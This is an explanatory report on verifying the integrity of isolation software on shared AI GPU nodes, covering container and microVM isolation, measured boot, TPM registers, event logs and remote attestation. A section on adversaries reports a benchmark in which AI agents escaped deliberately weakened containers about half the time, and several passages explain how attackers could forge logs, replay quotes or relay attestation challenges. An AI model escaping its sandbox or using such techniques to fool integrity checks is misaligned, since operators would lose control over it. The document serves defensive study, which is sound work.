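# Verifying the integrity of the software that isolates workloads on AI compute clusters

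## The software that keeps workloads apart on an AI compute node

Verifying the integrity of isolation software means getting evidence that the programs keeping jobs apart on a shared computer are the ones its operator meant to run. The methods come from general computer security. They matter for artificial intelligence because training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests) take place on clusters of expensive machines that jobs with different owners often share. One job may hold the weights of a commercial model, which are the numbers that training produces and which a thief can copy like any other file. Another job on the same machine may be running code that a language model has just written. An operating system kernel, some drivers and a few host programs keep the two apart. If someone has altered any of these, the separation may be gone even though both jobs still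 run normally.

A *node* is one server in an AI compute cluster, including its processors, GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), firmware and host software. *Isolation software* is the host software that keeps workloads apart: the kernel, the container runtime, the GPU driver and, if the operator uses one, a hypervisor, which runs virtual machines.

### An eight-GPU node

The example throughout is an NVIDIA DGX B200 in a cluster. According to NVIDIA, the machine has eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total, two 56-core Intel Xeon processors, 2 TB of main memory and two BlueField-3 network cards. It ships with Ubuntu Linux, the GPU driver, Docker Engine and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In the example, it also runs Kubernetes, the usual software for assigning jobs to machines.

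| Component | What it does | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Runs first on the main processors, sets up the hardware, starts the bootloader | A say over everything that loads afterwards |
| Bootloader | Loads the kernel | The chance to start a modified kernel |
| Linux kernel | Manages memory, processes and devices; enforces the limits on containers | Ordinary host memory and every container |
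| GPU driver | Gives programs access to the GPUs from inside the kernel | The kernel's own privileges |
| Container runtime | Sets up each container and its access to GPUs | Containers without restrictions |
| Kubernetes agent | Takes jobs from the cluster and passes them to the runtime | Choice of what runs, and the jobs' secrets |
| Management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control power, console and firmware remotely | A route to the host from beneath its operating system |
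| Network processor (DPU) | Handles network and storage traffic | That traffic, and possibly a path into the host |

The BMC and the DPU are computers in their own right, though they are easy to overlook because customers' jobs do not normally run on them. The BlueField-3 DPUs on NVIDIA's list of supported platforms have 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory and their own BMC, so a node with one of these cards has an additional management controller inside its network card. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for operators, recommends boot checks for every data-centre processor that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs.

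Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers lists the software versions used in testing: BMC firmware 4.0, Linux kernel 6.8.0-136, NVIDIA driver 580.173.02, separate firmware for the network cards and the drives, and several libraries and tools. An operator has to define "the intended software" by deciding which version of each piece is acceptable.

### Containers and the kernel they share

A container is an ordinary program, packaged with the files and libraries it needs, that runs with a restricted view of the machine. The Linux kernel enforces the restrictions. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017), a report for the US standards institute NIST, describes them. *Namespaces* give each container its own process numbers, users, file systems and network interfaces. *Control groups* cap a container's use of processor time and memory and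 can limit which devices it may open. *Capabilities* divide the powers of root, the administrator account, so that a program can get the ones it needs without the rest. SELinux and AppArmor, two add-on policy modules, control access to files and other objects.

Another mechanism, *seccomp*, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes for services from the kernel. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) consider it the most important of these security boundaries.

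When a job arrives at the example node, the Kubernetes agent passes it to the runtime. The runtime unpacks the job's files, has the kernel create the namespaces and control groups, drops the capabilities the job should not have, installs the filter and starts the program. From then on the kernel enforces the isolation, and the runtime matters mostly for how it set up the job.

Containers add little overhead because they need no virtual hardware or second operating system, but they share the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) showed this in *AI Code Sandboxes* by checking the kernel version from inside five sandbox products on one Linux host. The product built on runc, a standard container runtime, returned 6.8.0-100-generic, exactly the host's version. That container is therefore exposed to any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger and that the host has not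 patched. Filters and policies reduce how much of the kernel a job can reach, but according to the documentation of gVisor, an alternative sandbox, the same kernel still enforces them.

Tightening the filter helps only up to a point, because a filter strict enough to provide comfortable security will break real software. Agache and colleagues cite figures showing that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 device-specific commands.

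AI jobs make the problem worse because they need the GPU. Chandramouli notes that devices have no namespaces, so a container is given permission to use the real device, and its requests go to a driver inside the host kernel. Alex Zenla, chief technology officer of the security firm Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, told LinuxInsider that a bug in such a driver gives an attacker full access to kernel memory. She is right about the privileges, since a Linux driver module runs with the same rights as the rest of the kernel, but her claim is too broad because many bugs only crash the machine.

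### How a microVM differs

A virtual machine has virtual hardware and its own kernel. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine that holds a single workload. The best-known microVMs come from Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built on KVM, the part of Linux that turns the kernel into a hypervisor. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, the Firecracker product reported its own kernel, version 6.1.158.

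A job in a microVM makes its system calls to the guest kernel, so an exploit against that kernel gives the attacker control of only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a further flaw in the virtual machine monitor (the host program that supplies the virtual devices), in KVM, or in another part of the host kernel that handles the guest's traffic. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, bases its security argument on this need for a further flaw and reports that the hosted agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox both use Firecracker. Firecracker is also a small monitor, with about 50,000 lines of code compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the older general-purpose monitor, according to Agache and colleagues. KVM adds another 120,000 lines in either case.

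Firecracker does not currently suit the example node because its designers left out the GPU driver and the PCI bus, through which a server's GPUs connect. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) still lists GPU support among the features Firecracker omits. Operators of GPU nodes have other options, such as Kata Containers, open-source software that runs each pod (the unit of one or more containers that Kubernetes schedules) in its own lightweight virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes using Kata Containers with GPU support.

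A virtual machine isolates workloads more strongly than a container does, but not perfectly. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes a flaw from October 2026 in the host kernel's network code. A guest that sends malformed packets can read host memory and, according to the researcher who found the flaw, alter that memory under some conditions. The guests had their own kernels, but the host kernel still had to process their traffic. NVIDIA advises operators to keep each node to a single tenant where possible. This keeps other customers off the node, but one customer's jobs may still need to be isolated from each other and from the host.

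### Hashes, signatures and the trusted computing base

Software checks rely heavily on cryptographic hashes. A *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files. In this field, a *measurement* is a hash of code or configuration that the machine records before running the code or applying the configuration.

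A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a key. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved the file at some point. It stays mathematically valid even if the publisher later finds a security flaw in that version. The file's hash, by contrast, identifies the exact version.

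The *trusted computing base (TCB)* needs checking. NIST's glossary defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer that enforce its security policy. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure can break the isolation, whether or not anyone had good reason to rely on it. For containers on the example node, the TCB includes nearly everything in the table above, plus the chips. Moving jobs into microVMs removes the guest kernels from the TCB and adds the monitor, but the host kernel remains. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that Firecracker relies on Linux for scheduling and memory management, and so has a larger TCB than a design that did without it.

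### Integrity, correctness and configuration

According to a note in the entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in ATIS's telecommunications glossary, enforcing a policy depends on the correctness of the mechanisms, their protection, and the right parameters. People often use the word "secure" for all three properties without distinguishing them.

*Integrity* means that the software is the intended software. *Correctness* means that it has no exploitable flaw. *Configuration* here means that its settings make it isolate workloads. Hashes and signatures provide evidence of integrity, but almost none of correctness or configuration.

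GhostLock is an example of intended software that was not correct. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* describes a bug that entered Linux in 2011 and has shipped in every mainstream distribution since. It lets any logged-in user become root in about five seconds. Nebula Security, which found the bug, says its exploit works 97% of the time and also escapes containers. For fifteen years, a node could run a genuine, properly signed kernel that matched every expected hash and still have this flaw.

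A bad setting can also break isolation while every program on the machine still matches its hash. A container runtime normally accepts commands through a local socket. Chandramouli warns that an administrator can switch this to a network socket, and that an attacker who connects to it can start a container in privileged mode and gain root on the host. An operator can hash the settings file too, but a match shows only that the file is the one somebody approved, not that its settings are safe. Using a microVM does not guarantee isolation either. Of 14 kernel features that past exploits have used, Andronchik and Lokhmakov could reach 12 from inside one microVM product and 11 from inside a runc container. They stress that reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting it. One of the 12 was an interface to KVM that the product had left open to its guests.

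Verifying integrity is useful even though many break-ins exploit bugs in genuine software. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026, including flaws that don't allow an escape. A fix protects only the nodes that run it, and a security manager quoted by ITPro advises operators to verify the fixed kernel version on each system instead of assuming that the patch arrived. Reliable evidence of what each node loaded lets operators check this across a whole cluster. Code review, testing and careful configuration also help only if the node runs the software they were applied to.

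### The two adversaries

One adversary is an intruder who wants weights or data, who may be an outsider with a stolen password, another customer, or an administrator of the cluster. NVIDIA's article on confidential AI factories says that on a shared cluster, model owners fear that whoever runs the host will copy their weights, and data owners fear both the host and the model's owner. An intruder who tampers with firmware, either in the supply chain or through the BMC, is in place before the kernel starts.

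The other adversary is a workload that breaks out of its isolation. NVIDIA's article lists this among the infrastructure provider's concerns, since a tenant's job may contain malicious code or try to break into the host. The workload may also be an AI agent, a model that runs commands on its own to reach a goal, and it could break out without anyone intending an attack. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test that plants known kinds of container weakness and measures whether models can escape. Capable models do find and exploit these weaknesses. According to figures Zenla gave LinuxInsider, which cover nine models and 18 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time, and frontier models always escaped through common misconfigurations such as privileged containers. Because the testers planted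 the weaknesses, these rates measure skill at finding known mistakes, not the odds of escape from a well-maintained node.

The two differ in timing, which matters more for verification than motive does. A workload starts after the node has booted, so anything it does to the host happens after any boot-time check.

### From a clean attestation to isolated workloads

*Remote attestation* is a procedure by which one machine gives another signed evidence of its state, usually with the help of a TPM, a security processor that stores measurements. Suppose the example node passes. The claim that its workloads are isolated now needs five premises:

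1. **The evidence comes from this node and is fresh.** This is false if an attacker forwards evidence from a healthy machine, or replays a report from before the compromise.
2. **The evidence records faithfully what the node loaded.** This is false if some early component ran code without recording it, or if an attacker controls the hardware that keeps and signs the record.
3. **What the node loaded is what the operator intended.** This is false if the list of acceptable software contains something the operator never meant to allow, for example because an attacker got into the system that builds it.
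4. **What runs now is what the node loaded.** This is false if anyone has changed the code in memory since.
5. **The intended software, as configured, does isolate.** This is false if it has an exploitable flaw or a setting that opens a way out.

Therefore, workloads on this node are isolated now.

The argument is valid, but it needs every premise, and very different kinds of evidence support them. Cryptography can do much to support premises 1 to 3. A record of the boot is no evidence for premise 4, which concerns the hours or months since. Fragnesia, a kernel flaw from May 2026, shows how small a change after boot can be. Tech Times' *Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Users Root Access* (2026) describes an attack in which an ordinary user overwrites the copy of a system program that the kernel keeps in memory. The next person to run the program runs the attacker's code as root, while the file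 on disk is unchanged and would still match its hash.

Premises 4 and 5 also tend to fail together. Fragnesia was a bug in genuine kernels, and an attacker used it to change what was running. A workload that exploits such a flaw on the example node can break premises 5 and 4 within seconds of starting, while premises 1 to 3 stay true.

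## Measured boot

When a computer starts with *measured boot*, each program records a hash of the next program before running it. These hashes are the evidence for premise 2, which requires a faithful record of what the node loaded. They go into *platform configuration registers (PCRs)*, which are small stores inside the TPM. Software can add a hash to a PCR, but it cannot set the PCR to a value of its choice.

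### From power-on to a running kernel

When the example node powers on, its processors and its TPM reset together. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the industry standard for recording a boot, requires that the TPM never reset without the processors. An attacker who could reset the TPM alone could fill its emptied registers with measurements copied from a clean boot.

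The node then goes through these steps:

1. The processor runs a small block of firmware that only the manufacturer has the means to change.
2. That block hashes the rest of the main firmware, adds the hash to PCR 0 and starts the main firmware. This firmware follows UEFI, the usual standard for starting an operating system.
3. The main firmware records its own settings in PCR 1 and its secure boot settings in PCR 7. It hashes the drivers stored on add-in cards, such as network cards, into PCR 2 and runs them.
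4. The firmware adds a *separator*, a marker for the end of this phase, to PCRs 0 to 7. It then hashes the bootloader into PCR 4 and starts it.
5. The bootloader hashes the kernel and the kernel's startup files into registers from PCR 8 upwards, then starts the kernel.

Each stage has to hash the next one before handing over control. If a program hashed itself instead, an attacker's version could report the hash of the clean version. The first block has no earlier program to hash it, so it is a *root of trust*, a component the operator has to trust because nothing else checks it. On some servers, the processor hashes the first block before running it, which moves the root of trust into the processor.

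The chain of measurements can also break at the bootloader. The Trusted Computing Group's standard covers firmware and sets no requirements for bootloaders or operating systems. If a bootloader starts a kernel without recording it, nothing after that point is in the record. PCR 4 still shows which bootloader ran, so an operator can refuse any bootloader that doesn't record the kernel.

### The extend operation

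The TPM adds a measurement to a PCR with an operation called *extend*:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. The TPM joins the register's old value to the new measurement, hashes the result and stores that hash in the register. As *TPMSpy* (2026) explains, several components usually extend the same PCR during one boot, so its final value depends on all their measurements.

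A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Let the register start at 0, and let each extend compute

`new = (31 × old + m) mod 9973`

where m is the measurement and "mod 9973" means the remainder after dividing by 9973. Suppose that the clean firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 17, 42 and 88.

| Measurements, in order | Register after each extend |
|---|---|
| 17, 42, 88 (clean boot) | 17, 569, **7754** |
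| 17, 43, 88 (changed bootloader) | 17, 570, **7785** |
| 17, 88, 42 (last two swapped) | 17, 615, **9134** |

Changing one measurement changes the final value. So does changing the order of the measurements, because each step multiplies everything recorded so far by 31 before adding the new measurement. The real operation has the same effect because each hash is part of the input to the next.

A later program cannot erase an earlier entry. Suppose the changed bootloader is malicious. The firmware hashed it before it ran, so the register already holds 570. The bootloader controls the machine, but the TPM has no command for subtracting the 43 or setting the register back to 569. The bootloader can only extend the register.

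In the toy version, that is enough to hide the change. The attacker needs a third measurement that brings the register from 570 to the clean value of 7754. Since 31 × 570 is 17,670, which leaves a remainder of 7697, the third measurement must be 7754 − 7697 = 57. The bootloader extends the register with 57 instead of 88. The attacker can then claim that the measurements were 17, 42 and 88, and the register's value will match.

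The toy is insecure because anyone can work backwards from the value they want. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256. An attacker would have to guess measurements until one gave the clean value, and with about 10^77 possible values, no computer could feasibly do this.

*Peacock* (2026) describes extending as an append-only operation, and for PCRs 0 to 15 this holds until the whole machine resets. But any program on the host may reset PCR 16, which is for debugging, and the operating system may reset PCR 23, so neither is good evidence of what happened during the boot.

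Malicious code can still add misleading entries after its own. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a machine that tries several boot devices in turn. Malicious code on the first device could run, then record events that falsely show that the device failed to start and the machine moved on to the next. The hash of the malicious code remains in PCR 4, but a verifier who ignores failed boot attempts will miss it.

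### The event log

A PCR holds a single hash, 32 bytes long with SHA-256. If the value is wrong, you can't tell from the register alone which of dozens of measurements changed. The firmware therefore also keeps an *event log*, a list of the individual measurements with a description of each. The log is in ordinary memory because the TPM has too little room for it.

Anyone who controls the host can edit that memory, and the Trusted Computing Group describes the log as valuable but untrusted. A verifier tests the log by replaying it, which means repeating every extend in order and comparing the results with the values the TPM reports. In the toy example, an attacker with the changed bootloader might edit the log to read 17, 42, 88. Replaying this log gives 7754, but the TPM reports 7785, which shows that the log is false. If the values match, the verifier can compare each entry with the hashes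 of known software.

Replaying the log checks the hashes but not every description attached to them. An attacker may be able to relabel an entry without changing the result, so a verifier should identify software by its hash and treat the label as a hint. Manufacturers can make relabeling detectable by storing a hash of the whole log in a separate part of the TPM, but the standard does not require this.

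A replay can also fail on a healthy machine. The operating system may fetch the log before the firmware has finished adding to it, and the verifier then also needs a second table that holds the last events. The starting value can vary too. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes a prototype in which the TPM itself hashes the earliest firmware. PCR 0 then starts at 4 instead of 0, so a replay that starts at 0 gives the wrong result. The documentation of Dasharo, an open-source firmware, warns that failing to reconstruct some PCRs does not necessarily mean the firmware is faulty, because the programs it starts also add measurements.

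### The unified kernel image

A Linux kernel needs two other things to start. The *initial file system*, or initrd, is a small set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory and uses until it can reach the main disk. The *command line* is a line of text with options for the kernel. Both affect security, but a hash of the kernel file doesn't cover either. The initial file system contains programs that run with full privileges, and the command-line option `mitigations=off` turns off the kernel's defences against a class of processor flaws.

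On a traditional Linux system, the kernel, initial file system and command line are separate, and the bootloader has to measure each one. A *unified kernel image* puts them in one file that UEFI firmware can start directly. *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Image*, the UAPI Group's specification for the format, defines a file that begins with a small program called the stub, followed by sections for these components and other data. One signature covers the whole file, so an attacker cannot replace the initial file system without invalidating the signature.

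Before starting the kernel, the stub measures the sections in a fixed order. For each one, it extends PCR 11 with the section's name and then with its contents. According to the documentation of systemd, which manages startup on most Linux systems, nothing else uses PCR 11. An image's publisher can therefore calculate the expected value before any machine has booted the image. The values of most other registers also depend on the server's model, firmware version and cards.

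The publisher can put signed copies of the expected values inside the image. The stub does not measure the section that holds them, because adding the values would then change the measurement they are supposed to match.

This format does not guarantee a fixed configuration. Only the kernel section is required, and if the command line is missing, the loader may accept one from elsewhere. Separate signed files called add-ons can supply extra options or another initial file system. One image can also contain several *profiles*, such as one for normal use and one for a factory reset. The stub measures only the chosen profile's sections and those common to all profiles. Each profile can give PCR 11 a different value, so an operator who approves such an image has to decide which profiles to accept.

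### Secure boot and measured boot

*Secure boot* blocks any program without an accepted signature from running during startup. Measured boot records the program's hash and runs the program whether or not it is approved. A node can use either, both or neither.

If someone replaces the example node's kernel with an unsigned one, secure boot stops it from starting. With measured boot alone, the kernel starts and can do anything on that machine. The operator finds out only after checking the measurements, though that may still be in time to keep jobs and keys away from the node.

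If someone installs an old kernel with the GhostLock flaw on a node, the kernel's signature is still valid, so secure boot accepts it unless the firmware's list of forbidden programs includes it. Measured boot records the hash of that exact version, so an operator who knows which versions have the flaw can reject the node.

PCR 7 connects measured boot to secure boot. It records whether secure boot was on, which keys and signatures the firmware accepts, and which programs it forbids. When secure boot is on, PCR 7 also records which entry in the accepted list the firmware used to verify each program. An operator who checks only PCR 7 learns whose signatures the firmware would accept, but also needs PCR 4 and PCR 11 to learn which of that signer's kernels ran.

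Secure boot can block GPU drivers, which usually come from outside the operating system's official distribution, so AI operators have a practical reason to leave it off. *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem for virtual machines on Google's Compute Engine, where secure boot is off by default.

### Static and dynamic roots of measurement

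The chain described so far has a *static root of trust for measurement*, meaning it starts when the machine resets. To trust the kernel's measurement, a verifier has to trust everything that ran before the kernel, including the main firmware, the drivers from the cards and the bootloader. A flaw in any of these could let an attacker record a false measurement for the next stage.

A *dynamic root of trust for measurement* starts a second chain on a machine that is already running. In Intel's version, Trusted Execution Technology, software on the host runs a special processor instruction. The processor resets PCRs 17 to 22, then checks and measures a small module signed by Intel. That module measures the kernel or hypervisor before starting it. The new chain does not depend on earlier firmware's measurements.

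If ordinary software could trigger the reset alone, an attacker could clear the registers and fill them with the values that clean software would produce. The TPM therefore accepts a reset of PCR 17 only over a channel that the machine reserves for trusted hardware. The operating system started by the launch cannot use that channel either.

*TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, part of the documentation for TianoCore's widely used open-source UEFI implementation, assigns PCRs 17 to 22 to the dynamic chain. The static and dynamic chains share the TPM but are otherwise independent, so a verifier can check either or both.

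A dynamic launch shortens the list of software that the operator has to trust, but the main firmware still matters. On Intel and AMD servers, some firmware stays in memory after the kernel starts and runs at times with access to the whole machine. The firmware measures this code into PCR 0, in the static chain, so an operator who uses a dynamic launch still has reason to check PCR 0.

### A sample boot log

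*Measured Boot Attestation*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's Infra Controller, describes the log of a Dell server that booted *scout*. The controller prepares servers for tenants and reclaims them afterwards, and it uses scout, a small Linux system, to identify and check a machine. The log covers PCRs 0 to 11, so it belongs entirely to the static chain.

| PCR | Entries in the sample log | What a changed value may mean |
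|---|---|---|
| 0 | First firmware block and its version, main firmware, separator | Different system firmware |
| 1 | Boot order, boot entries, list of devices, memory-encryption settings | Different firmware settings or boot order |
| 2 | 29 drivers that ran before the operating system | A driver or card added, changed or moved |
| 3 | Separator only | Little, since the log has no component here |
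| 4 | A Dell system program, the file scout.efi, and the firmware's calls to them | Another program ran before the kernel |
| 5 | Separator and the firmware's handover to the operating system | An unusual handover |
| 6 | Separator only | Little, as with PCR 3 |
| 7 | Secure boot off, its keys and lists, DMA protection off | Different secure boot or DMA settings |
| 8 | The name scout.efi, separator | A boot file with another name |
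| 9 | Load options and entries for the initial file system | Different startup options or files |
| 10 | The single letter "s", separator | Little |
| 11 | Kernel, command line, initial file system and version data | A different unified kernel image |

PCR 8 and PCR 2 are less informative than they look. PCR 8 contains only a file name, so a malicious file also named scout.efi would leave it unchanged. The substitution would show up in PCR 4, which contains the file's hash, and in PCR 11, which contains its sections. PCR 2 has 29 real measurements, but the log identifies most of the drivers by size, memory address and hardware path instead of by name, so an operator who sees that a driver has changed may still have to work out which one.

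PCR 11 has two entries for each section of the image, one for the section's name and one for its contents, which is the pattern the UAPI Group's format produces.

The most serious findings are in PCR 7. The value `SecureBoot = 0x00` means secure boot was off, so the firmware would have started an unsigned program. Another entry shows that protection was also off for direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a network card read and write the server's memory without going through the processor. Without this protection, a malicious device could change a program in memory after the firmware had hashed it, and the log would still contain the original program's hash. This would make premise 2 false even if the TPM and the firmware had worked correctly.

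The server booted anyway, because measurement only records these settings and has no effect unless someone reads the record and acts on it. That may not happen if the operator adopts a machine's first measurements as the accepted values, as NVIDIA's controller normally does. A server that starts with secure boot off will then keep passing the check with it off.

NVIDIA uses the check only to confirm that the scout image stays the same from one boot to the next. It runs the check when a server first joins the cluster and when a tenant gives the server back, so the kernel measured in PCR 11 is scout's. A tenant's jobs run later under a different operating system, and this record contains no measurement of that system.

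NVIDIA warns that measured boot works best where measurements rarely change. Different server models record the same kind of information in different ways, so the example node would not produce the same values as the Dell server even if both ran the same version of Linux. Moving a card to another slot can also change PCR 2, because the firmware may then measure the drivers in a different order. Operators who require a fixed value for every register will have to investigate many harmless changes. They can avoid this by ignoring the unstable registers, but then they lose the evidence in them.

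### What the boot record leaves out on a GPU node

Suppose the example node boots from a unified kernel image with secure boot and DMA protection on, and every register has the expected value. The record covers the main firmware, the drivers that ran before the kernel, the kernel, its command line and its initial file system, but it omits much of the isolation software.

The GPU driver is usually a *module*, a piece of kernel code that Linux loads from disk after starting. PCR 11 covers the driver only if the operator has packed it into the initial file system. The container runtime and the Kubernetes agent also start later, from the main disk. Linux can keep measuring files after boot, but only if the operator has configured it to.

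The boot measurements also leave out settings. The files that define how the runtime restricts containers are on the main disk. The cluster's control software, which runs on other machines, makes other decisions, such as whether a job gets a privileged container. A node can therefore boot with all the expected measurements and be instructed a minute later to start an unrestricted container.

NVIDIA describes measured boot as unsuitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI. On the example node, that includes the firmware of the GPUs, the drives and the management controller. The Trusted Computing Group requires the main firmware to look for a management controller and record details such as its type and version. These details show that the controller is present, but they don't include a hash of the code it runs. The standard also forbids the controller from preventing accurate measurement,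 but this rule is for manufacturers and does not stop an attacker who has taken over the controller.

Some devices can report hashes of their own firmware through a protocol called SPDM. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that the main firmware request these hashes and add them to the boot record, and it may make this compulsory in a later version. The prototype in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* collects the hashes during startup and stores a record in the TPM. These measurements can go out of date, because an administrator or attacker may be able to update a card's firmware while the operating system is running, and the PCR keeps the old hash until the next boot.

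Measured boot leaves a larger gap on the network processors (DPUs). NVIDIA recommends boot checks for them, but its Infra Controller cannot use measured boot on them because they have no TPM. The host's PCRs could all match their expected values while a DPU was running altered software, so the operator needs separate evidence of the DPU's integrity.

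## Remote attestation

The example node stores its boot record in its TPM and memory, so a remote party cannot read it directly. In remote attestation, the node sends that party a signed copy. The exchange has to establish premise 1, that the evidence comes from this node and is fresh.

### The parties

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out the usual names for the parties in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard.

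| Role | Task | In the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The node |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a verdict | A service that the operator runs on separate machines |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The service that holds the keys to encrypted model weights; the Kubernetes software that places jobs |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The TPM's manufacturer |
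| Reference value provider | Supplies measurements of acceptable software | The server maker for firmware; the operator's build system for the kernel image |

A TPM does not collect measurements itself, so Birkholz and colleagues count the software that feeds it as part of the attester. One organisation can also have several roles. For example, a lab that rents the node might run its own verifier to avoid relying on the operator's.

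The relying party has to trust the verifier. It normally stores the verifier's public key and accepts any verdict with a matching signature, so an attacker who takes over the verifier can make every node pass. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party can require the verifier to attest itself before accepting its verdicts, but the relying party then needs its own way to judge the verifier's evidence.

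### From challenge to verdict

The exchange has seven steps:

1. The verifier picks a random number and sends it to the node with a list of the PCRs it wants.
2. An attestation agent, a small program on the node, passes both to the TPM.
3. The TPM puts the number and a hash of the chosen PCR values into a statement and signs it. The signed statement is the *quote*.
4. The agent returns the quote and the event log.
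5. The verifier checks that a chain of certificates connects the signing key to an authority it trusts. It then checks the signature and the random number.
6. The verifier replays the event log, hashes the resulting PCR values and compares that hash with the one in the quote.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values and issues a verdict.

The agent may be malicious, since it runs on the machine being checked. It can fail to respond, so the verifier has to treat a missing response as a failure. It cannot alter the quote without invalidating the signature, nor can it get the TPM to sign a forged quote, because the TPM will not use this kind of key to sign outside data that has the form of a quote.

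Each check stops a different attack:

| If the verifier skips | An attacker can |
|---|---|
| The signature | Send any PCR values |
| The certificate chain | Sign false values with a key made in software |
| The random number | Send an old quote from a clean boot |
| Which node the key belongs to | Have another machine answer |
| The log replay | Send a false list of what ran |
| The reference values | Pass with any software at all |

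The toy register from the last section shows why the random number is necessary. It ended at 7754 after a clean boot and at 7785 with the changed bootloader. Suppose an attacker saves Monday's quote, which contains 7754, and starts the changed bootloader on Tuesday. Monday's quote still has a genuine signature and the clean value, so without a random number the verifier would accept it. If the verifier sent 4410 on Monday and 6203 on Tuesday, it would reject the saved quote because that quote contains 4410.

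The random number that the verifier sends with each request for a quote must be long and unpredictable. If it had only four digits, an attacker who controls the node could boot the unaltered software, collect quotes for all 10,000 possible numbers, then boot the altered software and send the quote that matches the verifier's number. A 128-bit random number makes this infeasible. A long but predictable number, such as a counter, would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could collect quotes for the next few values in advance.

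The number shows only when the TPM signed the quote. If the node has been running for a month, a quote signed today contains month-old boot measurements. The quote also includes a count of the TPM's resets, so a verifier can compare two quotes to tell whether the node restarted between them.

### Tying the signing key to one TPM

A signature is useful only if the private key is inside a genuine TPM. The manufacturer gives each TPM a secret seed, from which the TPM derives an *endorsement key*. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the public half of this key. The private half never leaves the TPM.

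Endorsement keys normally decrypt messages and do not sign quotes. This is for privacy, since a permanent key that signed everything would let different verifiers recognise the same machine. The TPM therefore generates a separate *attestation key* for signing. The operator links the two keys when the node joins the cluster:

1. The node sends its endorsement certificate and the public half of its attestation key.
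2. The operator's registration service checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate.
3. The service encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and ties the message to a hash that identifies the attestation key.
4. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both private keys.
5. If the node returns the right secret, the service signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Without steps 3 and 4, an attacker could copy a genuine TPM's endorsement certificate, which is not secret, and present it alongside a key made in software.

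Registration shows that the key is in a genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is in this node. The attacker's laptop may contain one from the same manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to limit which machines the verifier trusts. The verifier can store the keys of individual machines, or the owner can act as an endorser and vouch only for machines it owns, which is easier when there are many. Either way, the operator needs a reliable record of which TPM went into which node.

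A virtual TPM, software that imitates a TPM chip for a virtual machine, may have no chip manufacturer to vouch for it. Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, asked who owns the seed of the endorsement key for virtual TPMs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and who signs the key. Customers need the answers because anyone with the seed could derive the same key outside the virtual TPM.

### Relaying the challenge to a clean machine

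Suppose that node A runs altered software and node B is clean. The verifier sends A a random number as a challenge, and A forwards it to B. B's TPM signs a quote, which A returns to the verifier. The signature is genuine, the number is fresh and the PCR values are right.

If the verifier has a record of which attestation key belongs to A, it rejects the quote because B's key signed it. If it accepts any key from the cluster, A passes attestation with B's quote.

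Even when the verifier knows the right signing key, a secret can go to the wrong machine. Suppose that a key service wants to send a decryption key to B, but A answers at B's network address. A forwards the challenge to B and returns B's quote, signed with the key the verifier expects. The verifier correctly approves B, but the key service then sends the decryption key over a connection that ends at A. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) requires that the environment the client approves also be the one that receives its data.

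One solution is to encrypt the secret to a key inside B's TPM. A can forward the encrypted message but cannot read it. The TPM can also be set to decrypt the message only if its PCRs have the approved values.

Another defence against relaying is to bind the quote to the connection. Both ends of an encrypted connection can derive the same value from its shared secret. B's agent combines this value with the verifier's random number, and the TPM signs the result. Suppose the verifier's connection to A has the value 31 and A's connection to B has the value 77. If A relays B's quote, the verifier rejects it because it contains 77 instead of 31.

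This works only if B's agent derives the value itself. If the agent passed any number it received to the TPM, A could request a quote containing 31, and the TPM could not distinguish that request from a legitimate one. The verifier therefore needs evidence that B is running the right agent as well as the right kernel.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that forwarding traffic is not always harmful to a service in a *confidential VM*, a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host. If an attacker forwards encrypted traffic and the connection still ends inside the approved machine, the keys and the readable data stay there. If the attacker ends the connection at a different machine, the connection's public key no longer matches the attestation evidence.

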